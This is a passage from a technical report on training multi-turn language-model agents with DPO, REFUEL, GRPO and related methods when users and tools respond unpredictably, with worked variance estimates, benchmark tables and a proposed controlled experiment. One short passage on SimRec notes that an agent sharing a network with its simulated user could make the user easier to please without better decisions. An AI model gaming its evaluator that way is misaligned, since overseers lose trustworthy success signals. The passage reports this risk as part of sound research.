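The new policy then becomes the reference. The next batch of comparisons has the same win rate, so the odds double again.

| Rounds | Gamble B, updated reference | Gamble B, fixed reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 80% | 67% |
| 3 | 89% | 67% |
| 5 | 97% | 67% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 67% |

With correct values, the policy would take the gamble less than 1% of the time after the first round. A fixed reference stops the error from growing but doesn't correct it. Sampling from the current policy also makes the problem harder to notice, because once the policy gambles 97% of the time, only 6% of random pairs contain both actions.

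Repeated rounds help when the loss gets the sign of a difference right but underestimates its size. For a gamble that gives +3.5 or −2.5 with equal probability, the masked loss yields a value of 0.09 instead of 0.50, but five rounds with an updated reference still raise the gamble's share from 50% to 99%. This may be one reason repeated rounds work well for math problems, where rewards of 0 and 1 usually keep the actions in the correct order.

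*TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes the same path for noisy preferences in general. The noise distorts one round's policy, and the distortion carries over because that policy becomes the next round's reference. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tested whether a trait grows when models train repeatedly on text from their predecessors. In most settings it didn't. It could grow when the same model continued DPO from cycle to cycle, but not when each cycle restarted from the initial model. The growth came from training each model toward its predecessor and away from the initial model, rather than from luck. Restarting works for the same reason as the fixed reference in the table.

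### REFUEL

Gao and colleagues combine fresh data with a different loss. Their method, REFUEL, repeats four steps:

1. Let the current policy π_t hold a conversation with a simulated user, and pick one of the model's turns at random.
2. Go back to the history s before that turn and sample a second reply from π_t.
3. Continue from the second reply to the end, again with π_t and the simulated user, and score both complete conversations with a reward model.
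4. Train the policy so that the difference between the two replies' log-ratios matches the difference between the two rewards.

```
loss = [ beta log( π_θ(a|s)/π_t(a|s) ) − beta log( π_θ(a'|s)/π_t(a'|s) )
         − ( u(τ) − u(τ') ) ]²
```

Beta here is 1/η in Gao and colleagues' notation. The two replies share a state, so the state's normalizer cancels and the method needs no value network. Each reward comes from a single rollout, so it depends partly on chance. The average reward over many rollouts is the reply's Q-value if the current policy generates the later replies.

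This Q-value contains no KL penalty, because the current policy is also the reference and its distance from itself is zero (derived here). Engineers therefore don't have to subtract penalties from the rollouts. However, one round only improves on the current policy. Repeating the steps with new conversations moves the model closer to the best policy.

### Squared loss and logistic loss

REFUEL gets the right value from single rollouts because of the square. Let d again be the difference in log-ratios between gamble A and the safe action, times beta. Setting the slope of each average loss to zero gives

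```
squared:    0.3 · (d − 4) + 0.7 · (d + 1) = 0          so d =  0.50

logistic:   σ(d) = 0.3 · σ(4) + 0.7 · σ(−1) = 0.483    so d = −0.07
```

The slope of the squared loss is proportional to the gap between d and the observed difference. At d = 0.50, a gap of 3.5 that occurs 30% of the time balances a gap of 1.5 that occurs 70% of the time, so luck cancels just as it does in the rewards. The logistic loss turns each reward difference into a win probability before averaging, so the large win counts for too little. Gao and colleagues' DPO baselines lose even more information, because their labels record only which conversation has the higher reward. Such labels would give gamble A a value of −0.85.

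The squared loss therefore has the same effect as averaging several rollouts before each comparison, except that it averages over the whole dataset. However, it needs numerical rewards. An engineer with only comparisons has to fit a reward model first, and any error in that model carries over to the regression targets.

Gao and colleagues also prove a guarantee that allows random user replies. After T rounds, the gap between the best policy so far and any comparison policy is at most of the order of

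```
H · sqrt( 1/T )  +  H · sqrt( C_s · C_a · ε )
```

H is the number of turns, and ε is the average squared error in the fitted differences between Q-values. C_s and C_a measure how much more often the comparison policy reaches a state or chooses a reply, respectively, than the policies that collected the data did. If those policies never try a good reply, C_a is infinite for any comparison policy that uses that reply, and the guarantee doesn't cover it. Gao and colleagues therefore don't claim that REFUEL finds the best policy overall.

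### Experiments with a simulated user

The main experiment starts from prompts in UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning tasks and general chat. Llama-3.1-70B-it simulates the user by generating a reason for the next question and then the question itself, based on the dialogue so far. The experiment trains Llama-3-8B-it. GPT-4 compares the trained model's conversations with those of the original model on 500 test prompts, so a 50% win rate means no improvement.

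The baselines differ in their data and loss. Some train only on the last turn, using recorded histories or histories from the current policy. Others train on any turn and continue the conversation from both replies to the end, but start from recorded histories. REBEL, an earlier method from the same group, applies the same squared loss as REFUEL to a single turn.

| Method | Win rate, turn 1 | Win rate, turn 5 | Average of five turns |
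|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, last turn, recorded histories and replies | 51.2 | 46.8 | 45.8 |
| DPO, last turn, recorded histories, fresh replies | 56.2 | 48.8 | 51.6 |
| DPO, last turn, fresh histories and replies | 56.8 | 52.4 | 53.7 |
| DPO, any turn, recorded histories | 57.4 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| REBEL, last turn, recorded histories and replies | 51.6 | 42.2 | 46.7 |
| REBEL, last turn, recorded histories, fresh replies | 60.0 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
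| REBEL, last turn, fresh histories and replies | 55.2 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| REBEL, any turn, recorded histories | 58.3 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| REFUEL, one round | 54.6 | 59.4 | 56.3 |
| REFUEL, two rounds | 55.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

The type of data mattered more than the loss. Fresh replies raised the average by about 5 points for REBEL and 6 for DPO, and fresh histories added another 2 to 3. Switching from DPO's loss to the squared loss on the same kind of data changed the average by −0.1 to +1.5 points. Each single-turn win rate has a standard error of about 2 points (calculated here), so the effect of the loss could be due to chance.

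That comparison is a weak test of the squared loss, though. In the runs that train only on the last turn, no user reply follows that turn, so randomness in the user's replies can't affect the result. The 1.5-point gain came from the runs that train on any turn, the only pair of baselines where this randomness could matter. Even in those runs, more than half of the recorded dialogues had a single turn, and a user reply followed the chosen turn in only about 28% of pairs (calculated here).

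REFUEL and REBEL with recorded histories both use the squared loss, but REFUEL scored 2.5 points higher on average. Part of this lead may come from training on more long conversations, since five-turn dialogues made up 20% of REFUEL's data but only 3% of the recorded histories. On the first turn, REFUEL did worse than several baselines, and on the second it did slightly worse than DPO trained on any turn, but it beat every baseline from the third turn on. It also beat Llama-3.1-70B-it on the fourth and fifth turns, although the larger model had the higher average, 61.2%. The second round of REFUEL added only 0.3 points.

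In another experiment, the user's questions came from the dataset and didn't depend on the model's answers. REFUEL won 79.6% of comparisons with the untrained model on UltraInteract, against 73.4% for REBEL trained on the last turn of fresh conversations. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, REFUEL won 82.8% and REBEL won 80.2%. Because both continuations in a pair face the same questions, these leads show the benefit of training earlier turns to increase the reward of the whole conversation, but they are only weak evidence of how well REFUEL handles an unpredictable user.

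### Rollout costs and noisy targets

A REFUEL pair requires generating fewer turns than the earlier scheme with eight rollouts per reply. For a conversation with ten model turns, a pair takes 15.5 turns on average, ten for the original conversation and 5.5 for the second continuation, compared with 72 for the eight-rollout scheme (calculated here). However, the simulated user has to answer in every continuation, and each pair trains only one turn. Training on UltraInteract with the simulated user took two hours per round on eight H100 GPUs. Gao and colleagues left out PPO as a baseline because its extra value network would need too much memory.

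Single rollouts also make the targets noisy. For gamble A, the reward difference has a standard deviation of 2.3 and an expected value of 0.5, so it takes about 84 comparisons for the average to be two standard errors above zero. Long conversations rarely repeat word for word, so the network has to average over similar histories. If it memorizes individual histories instead, it learns that the gamble was worth 4 in some conversations and −1 in others, which doesn't help it in a new conversation.

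The simulator's accuracy also limits this method, because any error in how often simulated users give a good reply carries over to the policy, as it does with the adaptive margin. Gao and colleagues' simulated user has no hidden goal and always asks another question. A real customer may give up halfway, which a model trained with this simulator would not have learned to prevent.

### Newer methods that train on current conversations

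Many recent systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. The model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO raises the probability of attempts that scored above the group's average. The usual version divides each attempt's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Su and colleagues use GRPO for agents that work with software, and *MIMESIS* (2026) uses it for conversations with a simulated user. Both leave observations out of the loss.

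Reinforcement learning avoids label averaging because it averages rewards, but dividing by the standard deviation can bring back a similar error. In a group of two, the better attempt always gets +1 and the worse one −1, however far apart their rewards are. GRPO then uses only which attempt won, as if it were training on error-free preference labels. In larger groups, a lucky +4 raises the standard deviation, which reduces that reward's effect. If the policy starts by taking gamble A half the time, groups of 2, 4 or 8 push it away from this good gamble on average, while groups of 16 push it toward it (worked here). Leaving out the division avoids the problem. With rewards of only 0 and 1, the average push is in the right direction for any group size (derived here).

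*Iterative Policy Optimization* averages out the randomness in returns before applying GRPO. Its method, IterPO, logs complete conversations with the current policy and trains a network to estimate Q by predicting the final return from a history and a reply. GRPO then compares several replies to the same history by their estimated Q, without continuing any of the conversations. Users take part only when the model is deployed to collect the next batch, so training needs no simulator. According to the paper, REFUEL needs a pair of rollouts for each state.

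The experiments simulate this cycle with six negotiation tasks, in which a second language model plays the other party. Each of the four rounds collects 400 conversations. The table shows the average return on new scenarios, and the return is higher for better deals and for quicker ones. KTO learns here from whole conversations, both those that ended in an agreement and those that didn't. The single-turn version of GRPO ignores what happens after each turn.

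| Task | Starting model | KTO | Single-turn GRPO | IterPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling on Craigslist | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Splitting money | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Dividing items | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Job offer | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Project alliance | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

IterPO came first on five of the six tasks. Because the other party's replies vary, these tasks are closer to the problem of random users than the math experiments are. But KTO's training signal was only whether the parties agreed, while IterPO's also included how good the deal was, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging over random replies. According to the paper, Q will probably be harder to estimate in very long or very random conversations. A policy that nearly always gives the same reply also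 produces too little data about the alternatives.

Su and colleagues address a more extreme lack of coverage. If every attempt at a task fails, all the rewards in the group are equal and GRPO learns nothing from the task. When too few attempts succeed, their method has another model write a short hint and samples the task again with the hint in the context. The hint stays in the context during the update, so the model is never trained to imitate a decision without the information behind it. The average score was 7% to 58% higher in relative terms than with plain GRPO, and the trained agents worked without hints.

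Training may not have to alternate so closely with sampling. *DRIFT* separates the two, fine-tuning on weighted samples, and matched or beat reinforcement learning on most benchmarks. But its user turns are stock messages, so the result doesn't extend to users who reply unpredictably.

Work with less predictable users still relies on simulators. *MIMESIS* trains one and then freezes it, so the probabilities of the user's replies stay the same throughout the agent's training. *SimRec* (2026), which trains agents for shopping-style recommendation dialogues, can use a separate language model as the user or let the agent's own network play both roles. When one network plays both roles, every update to the agent may also change the simulated user, which could become easier to please without the agent making better decisions (derived here). *SimRec* limits this risk by checking each recommended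 item against a list of correct ones in code, so the simulated user's approval doesn't decide whether the agent succeeded.

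## How random users and tools are, and what that decides

The harm a random user does to M-DPO depends on how much her replies change the expected reward, not on how much their wording varies. The dispute over the masked loss is therefore partly empirical, and measurements on agent benchmarks can narrow it.

When the same task succeeds in one run and fails in the next, the cause may be the tokens the model sampled, the user's or tool's response, or inconsistent scoring. Only the user's or tool's response enters the leftover term. The model's sampling does not break the reward identity, because the log-ratios cover every token the model chose.

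### What repeated runs can show

Benchmarks usually report how much the average score varies, which is a poor measure of how much single conversations vary. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) uses simulated users with different personas and compares models on 1,086 chat and web tasks. It ran two models three times each and found standard deviations of at most 2 points. If every outcome on 1,086 tasks were a coin toss, the average would still have a standard deviation of only 1.5 points (calculated here).

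*AgentLens* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, ran the same model five times. The overall score had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale of 100, but 16 of the 32 combinations of scenario and persona passed the formal checks in some runs and failed in others.

Variation within a task puts an upper limit on the leftover term. Let p be the chance of success on one task. The result is 1 or 0, so its variance over repeated runs is p(1 − p), and this splits into parts (derived here):

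```
p(1 − p)  =  variance from the model's choices
           + variance from observations
           + variance from the scorer
```

The expected reward changes when the model takes its turn and again when the user or tool responds. Each change averages zero given what came before, so the variances add. The part from user and tool responses is the variance of the leftover term, except that it uses the expected reward of the model that ran the task instead of the soft value of the optimal policy.

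Three other studies provide figures for this calculation. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) ran the 115 retail tasks of τ-bench three times with each of four simulated users, always with GPT-4o as the agent. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) ran agents with web search 64 times on each question. Its hardest questions come from level 3 of GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that require tools and many steps. *WatchPoint* (2026), a web-development benchmark, has a simulated user who speaks only after a first attempt has failed, so differences between first attempts can't come from the user.

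| Runs | What could vary | Variance within a task | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seshadri and colleagues, GPT-4o | Model, simulated user | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| *AgentLens*, GLM-5.1 | Model, environment | 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.32 to 0.39 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues, GPT-4o, GAIA level 3 | Model, web search | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues, GPT-5, GAIA level 3 | Model, web search | 0.09 | 0.30 |
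| *WatchPoint*, M2.7, first attempts | Everything except the user | 0.06 | 0.24 |

The numbers in the table are averages over tasks, calculated here from published results. The τ-bench estimate is rough because it comes from the spread of only three averages per simulated user. The true variance could be half the estimate or more than double it.

Mustahsan and colleagues report that 70% of GPT-4o's variance on the hardest questions comes from differences between attempts at the same question. That share is high mainly because the model failed almost every question, so its results varied little overall. GPT-5's share is 37%, but its results varied more in absolute terms.

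In *WatchPoint*, 113 of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail across two runs at temperature 0, a setting meant to make the model always pick its most probable token. This variance is nearly as large as on τ-bench, so attributing most of τ-bench's variation to the user would be a mistake.

Scorers also add randomness. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, repeated whole conversations and also regraded fixed ones. For two models, success rates varied by 0.70 and 1.21 points across repeated conversations, and by 0.79 and 0.95 points across regradings of the same conversations.

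### A worked estimate

Suppose that a user's reply leaves the model with a 0.4 or a 0.8 chance of success, with equal odds. The expected chance before the reply is 0.6, so the reply moves it by 0.2 either way. If further independent replies do the same, their variances add (worked here):

```
one reply:      variance 0.04     standard deviation 0.20
two replies:    variance 0.08     standard deviation 0.28
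four replies:   variance 0.16     standard deviation 0.40
```

The measured total variances in the table range from 0.04 to 0.15. One to four such replies would account for all of that variance, leaving none for the model's own sampling. It is therefore unlikely that every reply matters this much on these benchmarks, but conversations could average one decisive reply each.

A standard deviation of 0.2 is still large compared with the differences between training methods. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared three common reinforcement learning methods on six kinds of tasks with unreliable users and tools. The best and worst of the three differed by 0.3 to 2.9 percentage points, and the paper's proposed method beat the best of them by 1.3 to 6.5 points. But these are averages over many tasks, and a single decision, such as whether to ask before deleting a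 file, can change the chance of success by much more.

Comparing luck with reward gaps doesn't settle how wrong the trained policy will be, because that also depends on the judge. Let the alternative to the uncertain reply be an action with a sure value of 0.55, so that the correct difference is 0.05. The judge sees which reply arrived and compares the resulting values. The masked loss then fits the following differences (all worked here):

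| Judge | Uncertain action preferred | Fitted difference |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, rewards from 0 to 1 | 51.2% | 0.049 |
| Ten times as sensitive to differences | 55.3% | 0.021 |
| Never makes a mistake | 50.0% | 0 |

With the first judge, the rewards differ so little that label averaging does no noticeable harm. With the more sensitive judge, it hides more than half of the difference. Label averaging can also reverse the order of the two actions when good and bad replies aren't equally likely. If the good reply comes 60% of the time, the uncertain action has an average reward of 0.64. That is worse than a certain reward of 0.66, but the judge who never errs prefers the uncertain action 60% of the time, and the more sensitive judge prefers it 51% of the time.

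The unmasked loss does worse here with labels from either of the first two judges. With beta at 0.1, it gives the original uncertain action a value of 0.73 instead of 0.60 (calculated for this report). That excess is twice the largest gap between training methods reported above.

### Which replies change the expected reward

The best evidence on this comes from *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026), which kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 customer-service tasks and changed only the simulated user. Across seven simulators, the average reward ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 on all tasks and from 0.588 to 0.886 on retail tasks alone.

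Jain and Sandhu also checked whether each simulated user followed its private instructions. The most common fault was premature disclosure, in which the user volunteers information before the agent asks, as when one user opened with his name and phone number. This fault occurred 480 times in 2,618 conversations and lowered the agent's pass rate by only 4 points on average. In 134 cases, the user deviated from the goal, for example by stopping early or accepting a result that the instructions ruled out. These deviations lowered the pass rate by 52 points.

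If each case is a separate conversation, the variation in reward that comes with each fault can be estimated (worked here):

```
premature disclosure:   0.043 · sqrt( 0.183 · 0.817 ) = 0.017

goal deviation:         0.515 · sqrt( 0.051 · 0.949 ) = 0.113
```

So the rarer fault contributes about seven times as much. The second number may be too high, since a user may also give up because the agent is already failing. Jain and Sandhu ran each task once per simulator, so we can't tell from their data how much one simulator's replies would vary given the same history.

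Premature disclosure still affects training, because the training data would contain fewer examples of the agent gathering information. In successful conversations, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls when the user disclosed too much, although the reward was the same.

Some observations seem to change what an agent writes but not what it does. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) reports 84,540 trials in which an agent could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one. Showing agents what their peers had done had almost no effect on how often they took the small reward, but it did change the reasons they wrote down. Among agents that took it, 5% of those shown their peers' choices mentioned their peers, and none of the others did. The effect on choices is an average over everything the peers did, so a particular message,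 such as news that all the peers had taken the small reward, could still change what an agent does.

Simulators also vary their replies in harmless ways by design. Annotators checked 100 conversations for *VitaBench* (2025), a benchmark of everyday service tasks, and found that the simulator added details that made the dialogue more natural without changing what the task required. Counting different replies would therefore overstate the randomness M-DPO has to deal with.

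### Simulated users and people

Measurements with simulated users may understate how random real users are. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people playing the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks with 31 simulators, using the same agent throughout. People wrote short turns 29% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and were polite in 15% of their turns, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues describe the simulators as too uniform and too cooperative.

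Much of this difference is in style and need not affect the leftover term. But the agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators, so some differences do affect the reward. An adaptive margin computed with such a simulator would be based on expected values that are too high.

Seshadri and colleagues found that success rates measured with simulated users can be too low or too high. They chose 18 retail tasks according to how often GPT-4o succeeded in five runs with a simulated user. On tasks it had never solved, the success rate with people in the United States was 31%. The rate was 39% on tasks it had solved three times out of five. Part of the gap between simulated and human results would appear even with a perfect simulator. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row with probability 0.33 (calculated here), so some of the tasks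 that GPT-4o never solved failed all five runs by chance.

The same study found a success rate of 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. If users were evenly divided between the two, this difference alone would give a standard deviation of 0.06 (calculated here). If the dialect is apparent from the opening message, the difference is part of V(s_1) and cancels between two exchanges with that prompt. If the dialect becomes apparent only in a later reply, the difference enters the leftover term.

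Newer studies compare whole distributions of user behavior instead of averages. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) compares how much the total number of words written varies among simulated and real users, for conversations of different lengths. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares the spread of behaviors more broadly. A simulator could match people on these measures and still give the helpful answer too often.

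Benchmark scores can also disagree with human judgments of success. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people rated as successful 71% of the conversations that τ-bench had scored as failures, and they rated 33% of its successes as failed or only partly successful. Variances calculated from benchmark scores may therefore differ from those of a reward based on human judgment.

### Tools with changing output

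Tool output can vary greatly without affecting the reward. A clock returns a new time at every call, but the time usually matters only when a deadline is near. A live shop page may show different advertisements on each visit without affecting the reward, but a report that the last item has sold out matters.

Failing services are easier to quantify. Suppose a tool fails in 10% of calls, and the model has an 80% chance of success if the call works (worked here):

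```
the model can retry, success falls to 75%:     0.05 · sqrt( 0.1 · 0.9 ) = 0.015

the failure ends the task, success falls to 0:  0.80 · sqrt( 0.1 · 0.9 ) = 0.24
```

At the same failure rate, there is sixteen times as much luck when the model can't recover as when it can. An engineer can therefore reduce the leftover term by letting the model retry, without changing the loss.

Published figures for real tools don't separate these effects. Mustahsan and colleagues list latency, rate limits and unstable responses as sources of variation that most benchmarks don't quantify. They counted any attempt that took longer than 120 seconds as wrong, so a slow server could turn a success into a failure. The variance they measured combines these delays with changing search results and the model's sampling.

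### Experiments that vary the noise

Chen and colleagues come closest to a controlled experiment on training with random observations. They made simulated users ambiguous, inconsistent or long-winded, and made tools fail or return incomplete, misleading or redundant output. Training began without this noise. Whenever the model's success with noise came within 5 points of its success without it, the program made the noise more frequent and severe.

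In each batch, up to half of the attempts at a task had noise. The program compared each attempt only with others of the same kind, noisy or clean. This presumably keeps the model from getting credit for a clean run that was simply easier. All the methods in the comparison use reinforcement learning, so the results don't show how the same noise would affect a DPO loss.

*Stability of Preference Alignment for Multi-Turn Control with LLM Policies*, a 2025 workshop study, compares DPO, a related contrastive method and two versions of GRPO in a grid world and a racing task. It reports that the contrastive methods can make a policy worse when the data lack valid negative examples, and that they struggle to recover varied behavior. It also finds that adding imitation to GRPO helps in some settings. None of these findings concerns the amount of randomness in the observations.

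*RAGEN* (2025) trained language-model agents on several small tasks, including Frozen Lake, a game in which the player may slip in a random direction. PPO, which needs a value network, usually did better than GRPO, which doesn't, but on Frozen Lake it tended to collapse earlier than GRPO. *RAGEN* suggests that values are harder to learn when the environment is very random. If so, the adaptive margin would be least reliable in the environments where M-DPO needs it most. But this is only a possible explanation for results from one game, and *RAGEN* didn't test different probabilities of slipping.

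Jung and colleagues varied the terms of their DPO loss but not the randomness of the users. No experiment appears to isolate the effect of random observations on DPO.

### A test that would isolate the effect

*MDP Playground* (2019), a set of artificial reinforcement learning tasks with separate controls for random transitions and random rewards, is a useful model for a test of DPO. Performance fell gradually as either kind of noise increased. Random transitions lowered scores more during training than in a separate evaluation of the finished policies, so a test of DPO should evaluate the finished policies as well.

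The environment could be a short customer-service dialogue with a scripted user whose reply probabilities the experimenter knows. One parameter would change only the wording of replies. Another would spread out the values of the possible replies while keeping each action's expected reward the same. The optimal first-turn policy would then be the same at every noise level, so any drop in performance would come from the training method rather than a harder task. Some settings need an asymmetric spread, because a symmetric one often leaves the ranking of actions unchanged.

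At each level, the experimenter would train five policies from the same reference model, each on the same number of conversations: unmasked DPO, masked DPO, masked DPO with the adaptive margin, regression on reward differences, and a policy gradient that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Regression and policy gradients normally use numerical rewards, which contain more information than comparisons. To keep the data equal, the experimenter should train these two with rewards from a model fitted to the same comparisons, then repeat the training with the true rewards to measure how much the reward model's errors reduce performance.

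The margin also needs two versions, one with exact values and one with values from a trained network. If only the exact version works, the problem is estimating the values, not the margin itself. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) offers a sixth candidate. This method estimates the difference in value between two policies from preferences between their trajectories, and it was designed for random transitions.

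According to the derivations, the masked methods should perform alike when only the wording varies. As asymmetric luck increases, masked DPO should fall behind the exact margin and regression if the labels follow outcomes. If masked DPO keeps up, the leftover term matters less in trained networks than the derivations suggest. In a small environment, the experimenter can calculate each policy's expected reward and KL penalty because the script gives the exact probability of every reply. Without that calculation, comparing two success rates near 60% would take about 4,800 test conversations per method for a standard error of 1 point on the difference (calculated here).

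To find out where real tasks lie on this scale, one could stop a conversation after the model's turn, sample ten user replies, and continue the conversation ten times from each. In the example with chances of 0.4 and 0.8, the average outcomes for the ten replies would have a variance of about 0.06, with 0.02 from the limited number of continuations and 0.04 from differences between the replies (calculated for this report). For human users, ten people could read the same history and each write the next message.
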